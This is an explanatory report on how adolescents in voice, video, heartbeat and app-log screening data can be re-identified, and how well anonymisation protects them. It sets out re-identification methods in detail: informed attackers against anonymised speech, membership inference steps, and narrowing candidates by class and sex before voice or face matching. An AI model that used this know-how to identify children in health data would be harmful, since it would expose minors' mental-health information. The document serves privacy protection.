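A child's voice changes from year to year, which makes an old recording harder to match with a new one. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used yearly recordings of four boys and four girls from grade 1 to grade 4, roughly ages 6 to 10. A recogniser trained on children's speech had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.5% to 22.5% when both clips came from the same school year. When the clips came from different years, the EER was 23.4% to 40.3%, the upper end of which is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A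 version designed to handle growth still had an EER of up to 32.6% across years.

The study included only eight children, too few to establish how quickly voice matching becomes less accurate over time. The recogniser did worse between grades 2 and 3 than between grades 1 and 4, probably because the sample was so small.

These children had not yet reached puberty, when the voice changes more. According to *The interference of voice change on structural vocal cords lesions*, this change usually happens between ages 13 and 15 in boys and between 12 and 14 in girls, so many adolescents go through it when schools might screen them. Boys' voices drop by about an octave, which halves the frequency, and girls' by three or four semitones, or 16% to 21%. *Genetics and voice production in childhood and adolescence* gives a typical pitch at age 16 of 130 hertz for boys and 220 to 225 hertz for girls.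 Calculating back from these figures gives a starting pitch of around 260 to 280 hertz for both.

*Seven and up* reports that differences in pitch between males emerge before puberty and remain stable throughout adulthood, so a boy with a low voice for his age will tend to have a low voice as a man. This could help an attacker narrow a list of names, but many people share any given pitch. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that a voice sample reflects the speaker's body, language and circumstances at the time, and is "not a fixed biometric record".

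None of these studies tested a recogniser on the same adolescents before and after their voices changed. A screening recording of a 12-year-old boy would probably be hard to match with his voice at 18. But this protects him only if the attacker has no other recording of him from about the same age. If videos he posted at 12 are still online ten years later, an attacker can compare the screening recording with those.

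### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymisation changes a recording so that it sounds like someone else saying the same words. Tushar and colleagues adapted a common method to children. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network extracts the content, meaning the sequence of speech sounds.
2. Another program extracts the pitch contour, which is how the voice rises and falls over time.
3. A speaker-recognition network computes an embedding of the child's voice.
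4. The software replaces that embedding with one from a pool of other voices.
5. A vocoder, a network that generates sound, produces a new recording from the original content, the original pitch contour and the new voice.

Systems built for adults can make a child sound like an adult, so Tushar and colleagues retrained the content network and the vocoder on children's speech. The replacement voices came from a pool of 44 clips of 16 AI-generated childlike voices, not from real children.

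The table gives the EER before and after anonymisation. It also gives the share of words that speech-recognition software got wrong, as a rough measure of how intelligible the recordings were.

| Recordings | Age | EER before | EER after | Word errors before | Word errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 8–11 | 15.39% | 45.09% | 14.55% | 16.64% |
| English with a Mandarin accent | 6–10 | 4.32% | 39.88% | 27.26% | 43.36% |
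| English with a Mandarin accent | 11–15 | 2.24% | 38.46% | 12.03% | 23.61% |
| English with an Indian accent | 7–11 | 0.01% | 40.94% | 12.68% | 15.72% |

Word errors rose only slightly for US English, the kind of speech used to retrain the system, but almost doubled for the 11- to 15-year-olds with a Mandarin accent. A screening team would therefore need to test the method on its own pupils' language and accent. In a small listening test, 13 people judged that the new voices sounded unlike the originals but still childlike.

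Background voices make anonymisation harder. When the researchers mixed two speakers, they had to separate the voices before anonymising one. This worked worst for two children talking at once, because their voices are alike. The EER stayed high, but the words became much harder to recover. A team recording in a noisy classroom could face the same problem, and any classmate whose voice it fails to remove would remain identifiable.

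### When the attacker knows the method

Tushar and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker was a recogniser trained on adult voices. It also compared anonymised clips with original ones. If the anonymisation software is public, as theirs is, a better-informed attacker could go further by running recordings of known speakers through it, comparing the results with the anonymised clips, and training a recogniser to pick up whatever traces of the speaker remain.

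Tests on adults suggest that anonymisation protects speakers much less when the attacker can apply the same method to the reference recordings. In *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020), a baseline method produced equal error rates (EERs) of 47% to 58% when the attacker had only original reference recordings, which looked like full anonymity. The EERs fell to between 26% and 37% when the reference recordings had also been anonymised. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) trained recognisers on anonymised speech and found that the protection from several systems fell closer to the level of unprotected recordings, but stayed above it.

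Newer methods have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition to defeat seven anonymisation systems. The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with a standard attacker. The best anonymisation systems still kept it above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) adds that systems rated at 40% or more against the standard attacker dropped to the category that starts at 20%.

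The risk of re-identification also depends on the amount of speech. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) attacked the anonymised speech of 4,949 people with recognisers trained on the output of the same anonymisation system. For each person, the attacker had to pick the right voice from a pool of 21 to 22,024 named speakers. The attacker rarely succeeded for most people with one utterance per person, but linked most people correctly in every attempt with five. The utterances averaged about five seconds, so about 25 seconds of speech was often enough. A ten-minute screening session could easily contain several minutes of speech.

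An average EER can hide these differences between people, and the people who are easiest to link change with the attacker, the anonymisation system and the amount of speech. When researchers tested 18 combinations of these, only five people were among the easiest to link in all 18, while 87% were in that group at least once. A team therefore can't make a dataset safe by leaving out the most recognisable pupils.

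These tests of informed attackers used mostly adult speech, and the tests on children used an attacker trained on adults, so the figures of 45.09% and 38.46% for children are probably too optimistic. Researchers could check this by running children's recordings through Tushar and colleagues' published software and training a recogniser on the processed recordings.

### What screening needs from the voice

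Anonymisation has to remove the vocal features that identify a pupil and keep those that indicate depression or another condition, but some features do both. For example, people at risk of suicide may hesitate more or speak with a different pitch, and pitch and timing also help to identify a speaker.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict in *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection*, using recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 describing themselves. According to a standard interview, 53.4% of the adolescents were at risk of suicide. The researchers anonymised the recordings in several ways and trained a separate model on each version to predict who was at risk.

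One of the methods was tested both with and without the original pitch contour. The equal error rate (EER) was 35.5% with the contour and 47.5% without it, so the contour helped to identify the speaker. Discarding it also made the speech less clear and its emotional tone less similar to the original.

The model trained on original speech was 70.2% accurate. The best single method, which converts the voice but keeps much of the pitch contour, reduced this to 68.0%, with an equal error rate (EER) of 51.0%. Another method transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the text. This discards the pupil's pitch and rhythm entirely, yet the model was still 65.8% accurate. Averaging the predictions from these two methods gave 69.2%. With the other methods, the model was significantly less accurate than with original speech.

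The loss of one percentage point is uncertain because the researchers tested the models on only a tenth of the participants, or about 122 adolescents. One point is therefore about one person, and the real loss could be several points. Accuracy was also modest before anonymisation, since labelling everyone as at risk would have been right 53% of the time. The paper reports no test against an attacker who had trained on the anonymised speech. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026) criticises earlier clinical studies for testing privacy only with recognisers trained on original speech, which makes the protection look stronger than it is.

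Several of the same researchers later built an AI agent that tries different anonymisation methods on a dataset, measures the results and adjusts its choice (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*). They tested it on 14 clinical tasks, including the adolescent recordings. A method passed if the EER was at least 20%, the diagnostic model lost less than three percentage points of accuracy, and, where the speech contained private details such as names, software could find enough of them to mask. The agent passed on all 14 tasks, while the best fixed method passed on eight.

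An EER of 20% is a low threshold for anonymisation, because the recogniser still classifies four out of five pairs correctly. The team also tested an attacker with some knowledge of the system, and the average EER across the tasks was 33.8%. But this attacker was trained on recordings of adults reading audiobooks, anonymised with only one of the five methods available to the agent. An attacker trained on adolescents' voices and the method used to anonymise them would probably be more accurate.

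Anonymising a voice reduces diagnostic accuracy more for some conditions than for others. For voice disorders such as laryngitis, having a synthetic voice read out a transcript reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance, because it removed the hoarseness the model was meant to detect. Models for mental health and dementia usually lost less accuracy, perhaps because they rely more on words and pauses. *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (2024) also found that anonymisation alters the signs of speech disorders, but judged the overall trade-off favourable.

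A classification score can also fail to reflect a loss that a clinician would notice. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) concludes from listening tests that automatic measures of privacy and usefulness are not enough on their own. In the 2026 study, an expert compared original and anonymised versions of 350 of the adolescents' recordings and rated how well anonymisation preserved meaning and the information in the sound of the voice. On a five-point scale, meaning scored 4.78, but the information in the sound of the voice scored only 3.56.

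A screening team may not need to keep the audio. In the 2025 study, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points when a model was given only a synthetic voice reading the pupils' words. If a larger test showed a similar loss, a team could keep a transcript with the names removed and delete the recording, which would leave an attacker no voice to match. The team would still need to check the transcript by hand, because speech recognition makes more mistakes with children and misheard names are harder for software to find and mask. Someone who knows the pupil's story could also still identify them from the transcript.

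## Identifying a young person by face and body signals

One photograph can be enough for a stranger to identify a pupil by face, and families, sports clubs and schools often post photographs of children online. Identifying a pupil by voice requires a recording of the pupil speaking.

### How software recognises a face

Face recognition compares embeddings in the same way as speaker recognition. A detector finds the face, and software rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network trained on many photographs of each person then computes the embedding. An attacker could compare this embedding with those of the faces in a class photograph.

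*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys 112 methods of hiding faces from face recognition software. Researchers in this field most often try to defeat ArcFace, a recogniser trained to keep the embeddings of different people clearly apart. Modern recognisers cope well with changes of expression and lighting. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames, and an attacker needs only one sharp frame showing the young person from the front.

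### Landmarks, head movement and expression scores

Research teams that withhold the video often share landmarks, head position, gaze direction and expression scores, such as how strongly a student raised a brow. Because these files contain no images, people sometimes conclude that the data can't identify anyone.

Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Empathy Detection in Video Interactions*, are more cautious and rate frame-by-frame features of this kind as only "partial privacy", because other researchers have reconstructed faces from landmarks and inferred identity and age from similar features. They label summary statistics, such as each feature's mean and standard deviation over a whole recording, "strong privacy", but add that this does not mean anonymity.

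Even with that caveat, the label seems too generous for landmarks. A pupil's lips and brows move during a session, but the movements and the tracking errors partly cancel out over thousands of frames. Once software has corrected for the position of the head, the average location of each landmark therefore describes the resting shape of the face. If the tracking error in each frame were random and independent, with a typical size of 2 millimetres, the error in the average over 18,000 frames would be

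2 / √18,000 ≈ 0.015 millimetres

Averaging landmark positions across frames measures a face more accurately than any single frame does, although real errors are not independent, so averaging reduces them much less than it would if they were. The average strength of a smile reveals far less about bone structure. A team that shares summary statistics should leave out average landmark positions unless its model needs them.

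A result in the empathy study suggests that summary statistics can retain information specific to a person. Each of 42 people listened to up to three stories told by a robot, and models predicted from these statistics whether the person had felt empathy. TabPFN, a pretrained model, was 62.2% accurate when its examples could include other recordings of the same person, but 45.9% accurate, slightly worse than guessing, when they could not. The model may have matched recordings of the same person and reused the answer from another story. The evidence is weak because a version with further training did not show this drop.

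Virtual reality (VR) provides much clearer measurements of identification by movement. A VR system tracks the position and angle of the head and both hands, which gives 18 streams of numbers. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) used recordings of people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks. In one test, the researchers reduced each stream to its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which left 90 numbers per sample. Their model matched 69.3% of individual samples to the correct player, and it correctly identified 93.4% of players when it combined each player's samples. Reducing the recordings to summary statistics therefore did very little to protect those players from identification.

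Recording motion less often does not make people much harder to identify either. In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) prepared motion, gaze and face-tracking data from 27 survey interviews with adults in VR. Citing work by Nair and colleagues, they warn that head and hand motion still identifies people at 10 samples a second. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024) reports that accuracy fell by almost nothing when the frame rate dropped from 30 to 10 frames a second. Even at one frame a second, the model identified every user after combining that user's samples.

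In the same experiments, the model still identified every user after random noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres was added to the positions, which would make any single frame useless. Averaging probably explains this too. Averaging one minute of positions at 30 frames a second reduces independent noise of 2 metres to 200 / √1,800, or about 5 centimetres, and people's heights differ by more than that.

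Gaze is less identifying when it is sampled less often. Schrottenbacher and colleagues cite earlier research in which recognition from eye movements became markedly worse at 50 samples a second and below. An ordinary camera records about 30 frames a second.

The VR results probably overstate the risk from a seated pupil's head movements, because VR players also reveal their height, reach and how they swing their arms. However, a screening session gives every pupil the same prompts, which makes recordings easier to compare, as the identical block patterns do in the game. An attacker also needs a reference recording of the same person. Named VR recordings are fairly rare, but anyone can compute landmarks and head movements from an ordinary video a pupil has posted.

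A team could measure this risk before sharing any data. It could film 100 pupils twice, a few weeks apart, and count how often software correctly matches each pupil's two landmark files. It should then repeat the test using only the summary statistics it plans to release.

### Children's faces and growth

Face recognition software has more trouble telling children apart than it does adults. In a large test of commercial and research software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found more false matches among children and elderly people than among middle-aged adults, with a larger effect for the youngest children. An attacker who searches a huge collection of children's photographs will therefore get more wrong names than one who searches a similar collection of adults' photographs.

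Growth also weakens a face match, but slowly. Bahmani and Schuckers (2022), in *Face Recognition In Children*, compared photographs of the same children taken over time. Match scores had fallen measurably after six months, but the best recogniser still accepted 98.3% of pairs of photographs of the same child taken six months apart and 94.9% of those taken three years apart. At the threshold used, it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different children.

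At that threshold, a search among the other 24 pupils in a class would produce a false match about 2% of the time. A search of a school with 1,000 pupils would produce about one false match, and a search of a million children about 1,000. A pupil filmed at 12 is therefore easy to find at 15 if the searcher knows the school, but much harder if they know only the country. As with voices, a photograph from the year of the recording would remove most of the difficulty caused by growth.

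These figures do not establish how accurate face recognition remains over the six years from age 12 to 18. In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, Deb, Nain and Jain (2018) followed 919 children aged 2 to 18 for up to six years and found that accuracy declined with time, but face recognition systems have improved a great deal since then.

### Hiding the face without losing the signal

Face de-identification alters a picture or video so that others can't recognise the person but can still use it for another purpose, such as measuring expressions. In their survey, Wei and colleagues describe three stages at which a team can do this. The team can change the person's appearance before filming, for instance with special glasses. It can use a camera that blurs identity as it records. Or it can edit the finished video. Editing is the most flexible option, but an identifiable recording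 exists until someone deletes it.

*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods of editing faces. Some add pixel noise calculated to mislead face recognisers, while others use a generative network to redraw all or part of the face. The researchers tested the methods on 99,928 images of 2,069 people, checking whether three modern recognisers could still match each altered face to the original. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely software's readings of expression, gaze and pulse from the altered faces agreed with those from the originals.

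| Method | What it does | Faces hidden from recognisers | Expression score | Pulse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | Adds calculated noise | 93–96% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| TI-DIM | Adds calculated noise | 93–96% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| CIAGAN | Replaces the face | 93–96% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Chameleon | Adds calculated noise | At most 27% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| WeakenDiff | Redraws the face | Under 1% | 0.87 | 0.19 |
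| DeID-rPPG | Redraws the face but aims to keep the pulse | None | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Adv-Makeup | Adds make-up around the eyes | None | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Only three of the 12 methods hid most faces. The two that best preserved the pulse hid none, although one of them, DeID-rPPG, was designed to do both.

The methods usually preserve pulse less well than other signals. For 11 of the 12 methods, the pulse score was lower than both the average for visible features such as expression and age and the average for gaze and very brief expressions. A network that redraws the skin is unlikely to reproduce the tiny colour changes that remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) measures. The heart-rate part of the score reaches zero when the two readings differ by 20 beats a minute, so CIAGAN's score of 0.27 suggests a typical difference of about 15 beats. For TIP-IM it would be about 8. Those are large errors for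 a screening model that looks for modest differences between pupils. The pulse test used only 60 clips of 10 people, but a separate check against a contact sensor produced a similar ranking.

A team could avoid this conflict by measuring the pulse before altering the face, then sharing the altered video with the pulse estimates in a separate column. The team would still need the original video to correct those estimates later.

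TIP-IM looks like the best compromise, because it hid nearly all the faces from software and kept much of the expression. But it makes only small changes to the pixels, so a classmate watching the video would probably still recognise the pupil. CIAGAN hides the face from people too, but its landmark score was only 0.08, so a screening model that relies on facial geometry would get almost no accurate information about the pupil.

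Calculated noise may also stop protecting people when better recognisers come out. DiffAM, another method, was trained to mislead four older recognisers and worked poorly against the three newer ones in the comparison. A team can't recall copies of an altered video that people have already downloaded.

A school can learn little from the comparison about how well these methods protect 12-year-olds. Wei and colleagues drew their test set from about 70 million images of roughly 3 million people and balanced the final sample by gender and ethnicity, but not by age. Deb and colleagues had 3,682 images for their study of children. Bahmani and Schuckers say the lack of good public datasets that follow children over time is one of the field's main obstacles. Such datasets are scarce for good reason, since each one exposes more children's faces. But the shortage limits independent researchers more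 than a company that already stores millions of family photographs.

### Identification from a heartbeat

Some screening studies use sensors attached to the body. Wu and colleagues, for example, recorded adolescents' heart rhythms in virtual reality. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small wave, a sharp spike and a broader wave, and their shape varies from person to person.

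*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could use that shape to identify people in a public dataset. The attacker has some ECGs with names, perhaps from a leaked medical file or a wearable device, and trains a neural network on them. The network then estimates the probability that an unnamed ECG belongs to each known person. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the attacker treats the ECG as belonging to someone outside the known group.

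The researchers combined five databases, with 106 people in total according to their table or 109 according to the abstract. The network's headline accuracy was 85%, but it fell to 74% in the scenario the researchers consider realistic, in which the attacker does not know who is in the public dataset. At the threshold they recommend, the attacker wrongly matched 15.6% of unknown people to a known person and rejected 12.8% of known people as strangers.

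With a false-match rate of 15.6%, most matches in a large search would be wrong. If an attacker had named ECGs for 20 pupils and searched 1,000 unnamed recordings that included one from each of them, about 153 of the 980 recordings from other people would pass the threshold, along with at most 17 of the pupils' 20. No more than one match in ten would be correct. An attacker who already knew that a certain pupil took part would have a much better chance of a correct match, as with voices.

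The study also provides little evidence about adolescents, because its participants were aged 21 to 89 and many had heart disease, which can make an ECG more distinctive. The named and unnamed samples of each person seem to come from the same databases, and often from a single recording. A real attacker would usually have to match recordings made months apart on different equipment.

A watch or finger clip records a person's pulse wave by shining light into the skin. Earlier studies reported that software could recognise people from this signal with over 90% accuracy. Alecci, Laporte and colleagues (2025), in *What the Heart Can(not) Tell*, reproduced two of those methods and tested them on data from 42 university students who wore wrist sensors during lectures over a 13-week course. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect recognition and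 about 0 for guessing.

| Test | Method that names the person | Method that compares two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory data | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Students, samples from one day | 0.44 | 0.09 |

When the team trained its models on the first half of the course and tested them on the second, every score fell below 0.1. The team's own model reached only 0.16 even with far more training data. The models had mostly learned what a person's pulse looked like that day, which depends on things such as stress and movement, and had learned very little about features of the pulse that stay the same over time.

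Small groups had also inflated the earlier results. Recognition was almost perfect with two students and steadily worsened as the researchers added more, levelling off at around 35 students. Many published studies had only about 20 participants.

An rPPG estimate is usually rougher still. A stored pulse rate, such as 78 beats a minute, can't identify anyone by itself, because many pupils share it and it changes with activity. A full pulse wave contains more information. Sun and colleagues (2024) reported that they could verify people's identities from the shape of the wave in face videos, after removing the facial appearance. The results from the student lectures give good reason to doubt that this would work weeks later, and an attacker who has the video would use the face instead. The method shouldn't count as a practical threat until a test with a gap of weeks succeeds.

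An ECG may be easier to protect than a face. Ki, Park and colleagues (2026), in *REAN*, trained a network to make small changes to the waveform that mislead identity models but don't affect a model for diagnosing irregular heartbeats. They tested it on recordings from 186 adults. Before the changes, software identified the right person 96.4% of the time. Afterwards it almost never did, and the diagnosis stayed as accurate. Ordinary random noise also hid identity, but it ruined the diagnosis.

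Ki and colleagues think the separation works because identity depends mostly on the shape of the spike, while the diagnosis depends more on rhythm and the broader waves. That is encouraging for mental health research, which often uses the timing between heartbeats. A team that needs only the timing could store the beat times and delete the waveform. But two earlier anonymisation methods in the same comparison left 97% and 88% of recordings identifiable. One of them had worked against its own built-in identity model but failed against an independent one, so a team should not rely on a method's own test.

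### A match without a name

Most of these heartbeat experiments show that two unnamed recordings come from the same person, without identifying that person. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy*, call this "pseudo-reidentification" and define it as finding a pattern unique to one person without linking it to an outside identity. They review studies that did this with ECGs, fitness trackers, blood glucose monitors and retinal images, often with reported accuracies above 90%.

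Hallaj and colleagues help run a large diabetes project that shares its data openly, and they want such sharing to remain possible. They think an outsider is very unlikely to identify a participant, because usually only the original researchers hold the names. If the public treated each of these results as a successful identification, research teams might stop sharing data that could help patients.

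The objection is that linking an unnamed record to a person can take very little. An attacker who obtains one named ECG can compare it with the unnamed file, and a match identifies the whole record. Hallaj and colleagues largely accept this. They write that linkage to an outside identifier is the only step left, and that technology may make it easier.

The term "pseudo" should therefore be reassuring only to the extent that a named sample is hard to get. Few strangers have a pupil's ECG, although a hospital or a watch company might, but nearly anyone who knows a pupil can get a photograph. Calling a match between two unnamed face videos "pseudo" would be misleading, because someone could find the name in seconds with another search. Pulse waves are the hardest of the three to link to a name, since even a named sample from last month may not match.

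The distinction also matters less in European law than to researchers. The GDPR's introductory text lists singling a person out as one way of identifying them, so data may not be anonymous even if nobody has attached a name yet.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A trained model can leak information about pupils even if nobody outside the team sees a recording. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. This works because models often respond a little differently to data they were trained on.

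Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested this on encoders, networks that turn an ECG into an embedding for other programs to use. In the strongest attack, the attacker can see the embeddings and already knows some of the people in the training data. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker feeds many ten-second pieces of the target's ECG into the encoder.
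2. The attacker averages the resulting embeddings.
3. The attacker measures how far that average lies from those of the five most similar people known to be in the training data.
4. If the distance is small enough, the attacker concludes that the target was in the training data too.

For two types of encoder and two small datasets, the attack separated participants from outsiders perfectly. With SHAREE, a much larger dataset of people with high blood pressure, it detected only 26% to 28% of participants when the researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of outsiders were misclassified as participants. Hiding the embeddings did not always protect participants. One encoder also produced an error score for how well it filled in missing parts of an ECG, and in one small dataset that score alone was enough to detect most participants.

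The perfect results are less alarming than they sound. The two small datasets contained about 15 people each, and the researchers split them into groups for training the attack, setting the threshold and testing, so only a handful of people can have been left for the final test. All the outsiders also came from different datasets, recorded with different equipment, so the attack may have recognised the hospital's machine instead of the patient. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it would still be a leak, since it could reveal which institution someone attended.

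When someone learns that a pupil's data was used to train a model, the harm depends on who else was in the training data. If the developer used data from everyone in a school, the pupil's inclusion reveals little more than that they went there. It reveals more if the model was trained on patients. In Zeng and colleagues' sample, 70% of the adolescents had depression, so someone who learned only that a certain girl took part could infer that she had probably been diagnosed with it.

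Before releasing a screening model, its developer could leave some pupils from the same schools out of the training data and check whether the attack can distinguish them from the pupils who were included. Both groups would have used the same cameras in the same rooms, so differences in equipment could no longer explain a successful attack.

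## How combining data types makes identification easier

A voice match that is too weak to find a girl among 6,000 pupils can be strong enough to find her among 12. Someone who wants to put a name to a screening record can therefore use quasi-identifiers such as age, sex and class to rule out most candidates, then compare voices or faces among the few who are left.

### Shrinking the group

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified a governor's medical records in a supposedly anonymous dataset of more than 135,000 people. She bought a voter register and matched it to the dataset using only quasi-identifiers, namely postcode, date of birth and sex (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026, *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*). *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out that giving only two digits of the postcode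 and only the year of birth could have prevented the match.

Records with the same quasi-identifier values form an anonymity set. A dataset is k-anonymous if every set contains at least k records, so a guess about which record belongs to a person, based on those values alone, is right at most one time in k. A record is unique if it is the only one in its set.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, measure the average risk as correctness, κ, the share of people an attacker would match correctly:

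κ = (1/n) × (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_n)

Here n is the number of people and s₁ to s_n are the sizes of the sets they belong to. Each set adds 1 to the sum in brackets, because a set of six contributes six terms of 1/6. Correctness (κ) is therefore the number of sets divided by the number of people. A class of 24 that splits into four sets of six has a κ of 4/24, or about 17%. Splitting the same class into sets of 12, 9, 2 and 1 gives the same κ, but one pupil is then unique. This is why Rocher and colleagues warn that a low average does not make a dataset safe.

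A k-anonymity check would catch the unique pupil, but it can miss other risks. If all six girls in a set have high depression scores, a classmate learns a girl's result without knowing which row is hers. The check also covers only the columns that the team treats as quasi-identifiers. If each row also includes a voice embedding, an attacker with a recording of one of the girls can try to work out which of the six rows is hers.

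### How a match changes the odds

The odds that a record belongs to a certain girl are the chance that it is hers divided by the chance that it is not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more likely the evidence is if the record belongs to a particular child than if it belongs to someone else. If a voice recogniser matches 80% of pairs of recordings from the same person and 0.8% of pairs from different people, a match has an LR of 100.

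A dataset about the size of AdoDAS might have 6,000 pupils in 250 classes of 24, with 12 girls in each class. An attacker has a clip of one girl's voice, knows that she took part, and finds a record that matches with a likelihood ratio of 100. The match raises the odds that the record is hers from 1 to 5,999 to 100 to 5,999, a probability of 1.6%. If the attacker also knows her class and sex, only 12 records are possible, and the odds before the match are 1 to 11.

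| What the attacker knows | Odds before any match | Probability after one match | After two independent matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took part | 1 to 5,999 | 1.6% | 63% |
| She took part, her class and her sex | 1 to 11 | 90% | 99.9% |

Knowing her class and sex multiplies the odds of identifying her correctly by about 545, more than five times as much as the voice match does. Group size also explains why false matches outnumbered true ones in the largest searches by Wiepert and colleagues.

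The attacker may not be sure that she took part. If there is only a 50% chance that she is one of the 12 girls in the file, the odds that a given record is hers start at 1 to 23, and one match raises the probability to 81% instead of 90%.

A ratio of 100 is modest for a face. Bahmani and Schuckers' results for photographs of children taken three years apart imply a ratio of 949 (94.9% divided by 0.1%). At that ratio, the probability that a match is the right child would be about 14% across all 6,000 pupils and 99% among the 12.

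### When two signals overlap

These calculations give too high a probability if two pieces of evidence partly repeat each other. An attacker who has already narrowed the search to girls can't give a voice match full weight, because the match may partly reflect that the voice sounds like a girl's. If no boy's voice would match, false matches are twice as common among girls as among all pupils. A ratio of 100 across the dataset then becomes 50 among the 12 girls, and the probability falls from 90% to 82%.

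Research on matching voices to faces suggests how much the two have in common, which matters when a team releases only audio and the attacker has only a photograph. *Linking Faces and Voices Across Languages* (Moscati, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used recordings of bilingual celebrities. The best entry had an equal error rate of 23.99%, against 41.57% for the organisers' baseline. The winners added networks that estimate age and sex from both the face and the voice, as described in *Shared Multi-modal Embedding Space for Face-Voice Association* (Simic, Riedhammer and Bocklet, 2025).

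Some of the apparent accuracy of face-voice matching systems comes from telling men from women. The plan for the next competition, *Face-voice Association across LAnguages and Gender (FLAG) 2027 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Moscati, Khandoker and colleagues, 2026), reports that a baseline system had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.1% for English and 32.9% for Bengali on the evaluation data. When every wrong face was of the same sex as the speaker, the EER rose to 39.4% and 39.9%. At an EER of 39.4%, the system is only about 1.5 times as likely to accept a true match as a false one. An accepted match would therefore raise the probability that a voice belongs to a particular girl among 12 classmates from 8% to only 12%, so an attacker with her photograph but no recording of her voice would gain little from this baseline.

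A face match and a pulse match from the same video are a particularly poor pair. Software reads both from the same skin pixels, so the lighting, camera, compression and head movements affect both. To multiply the two ratios correctly, the attacker needs

LR₂ = P(pulse match | face match, right pupil) / P(pulse match | face match, wrong pupil)

Suppose the face match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the right pupil always passes the pulse test. If one in 100 of the wrong pupils who passed the face test also pass the pulse test, the pulse test also has a ratio of 100, and the probability that a pupil who passes both tests is the right one among 6,000 is 63%. If one in ten pass because both tests use the same video, the pulse test's ratio is 10 and the probability is 14%. If all of them pass, the pulse test adds nothing and the probability stays at 1.6%, the same as for the face match alone.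 An electrocardiogram from separate electrodes would be closer to independent evidence, although heartbeat matches were often wrong too.

Overlap makes an attacker less certain, but the attacker needs only one good match to identify a record. A team that disguises the voice but leaves detailed facial landmarks in place may therefore have protected very little.

### Who knows a pupil's class

Everyone at the school and most parents can find out which class a pupil is in. An outsider may find it in a team photo caption, a school newsletter or a birthday post.

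Replacing the class name with a code, such as C117, helps less than it seems to. A pupil who gets hold of the file can look for the answers they gave the robot. If they recognise them, they learn which code stands for their class, which narrows the search for all 23 classmates.

The session time can be even more revealing. If a robot screens one pupil at a time, anyone who remembers which pupil left the maths lesson at 9.40 on Tuesday can identify that pupil's record from its timestamp.

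Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, studied a semester of logs from an e-book system used by 752 pupils at a Japanese secondary school. Knowing four randomly chosen minutes in which a pupil had used the system was enough to single out 91.3% of pupils. Ito and colleagues stress that being unique is different from being re-identified, since an attacker still has to learn those four times from somewhere, such as a pupil's social media posts about studying.

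Rounding the times to dates left almost nobody at the school unique, even to someone who knew eight dates. In a university course of 51, the same rounding still left several students exposed, probably because students there did not open the material every day. A screening team would have to check its own data before relying on this rounding.

### Adolescents' app logs

Some screening apps also record how a young person uses their phone. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such logs identify people, using data from 243 Danish adolescents aged 13 to 17. The logs covered up to ten social media apps over six weeks and contained no messages or other content.

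The researchers split each adolescent's log into a first and second half by time. They described each half by the share of use for each app, the order in which the adolescent switched between apps, and the times of day and week when they were active. Software then compared each first half with the second halves of all 243 logs. The top match was correct for 22.22% of the adolescents (54 of them), compared with 0.41% expected by chance. The correct log was among the top five matches for 39.51%. Using timing alone, with no information about which apps were opened, the software still matched 18.52% correctly.

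It was almost as accurate for 262 Germans aged 14 to 25 (21.76%), and got 15.27% right among 1,467 users worldwide.

Nobody in this study linked a log to a named person. An attacker would need a named log from the same phone to do so, which few besides app companies are likely to have. The attacker's first guess would also be wrong more than three-quarters of the time. But that guess would still multiply the odds that the log belongs to the guessed person by about 69, not far below the voice match in the worked case, and someone could combine it with other evidence.

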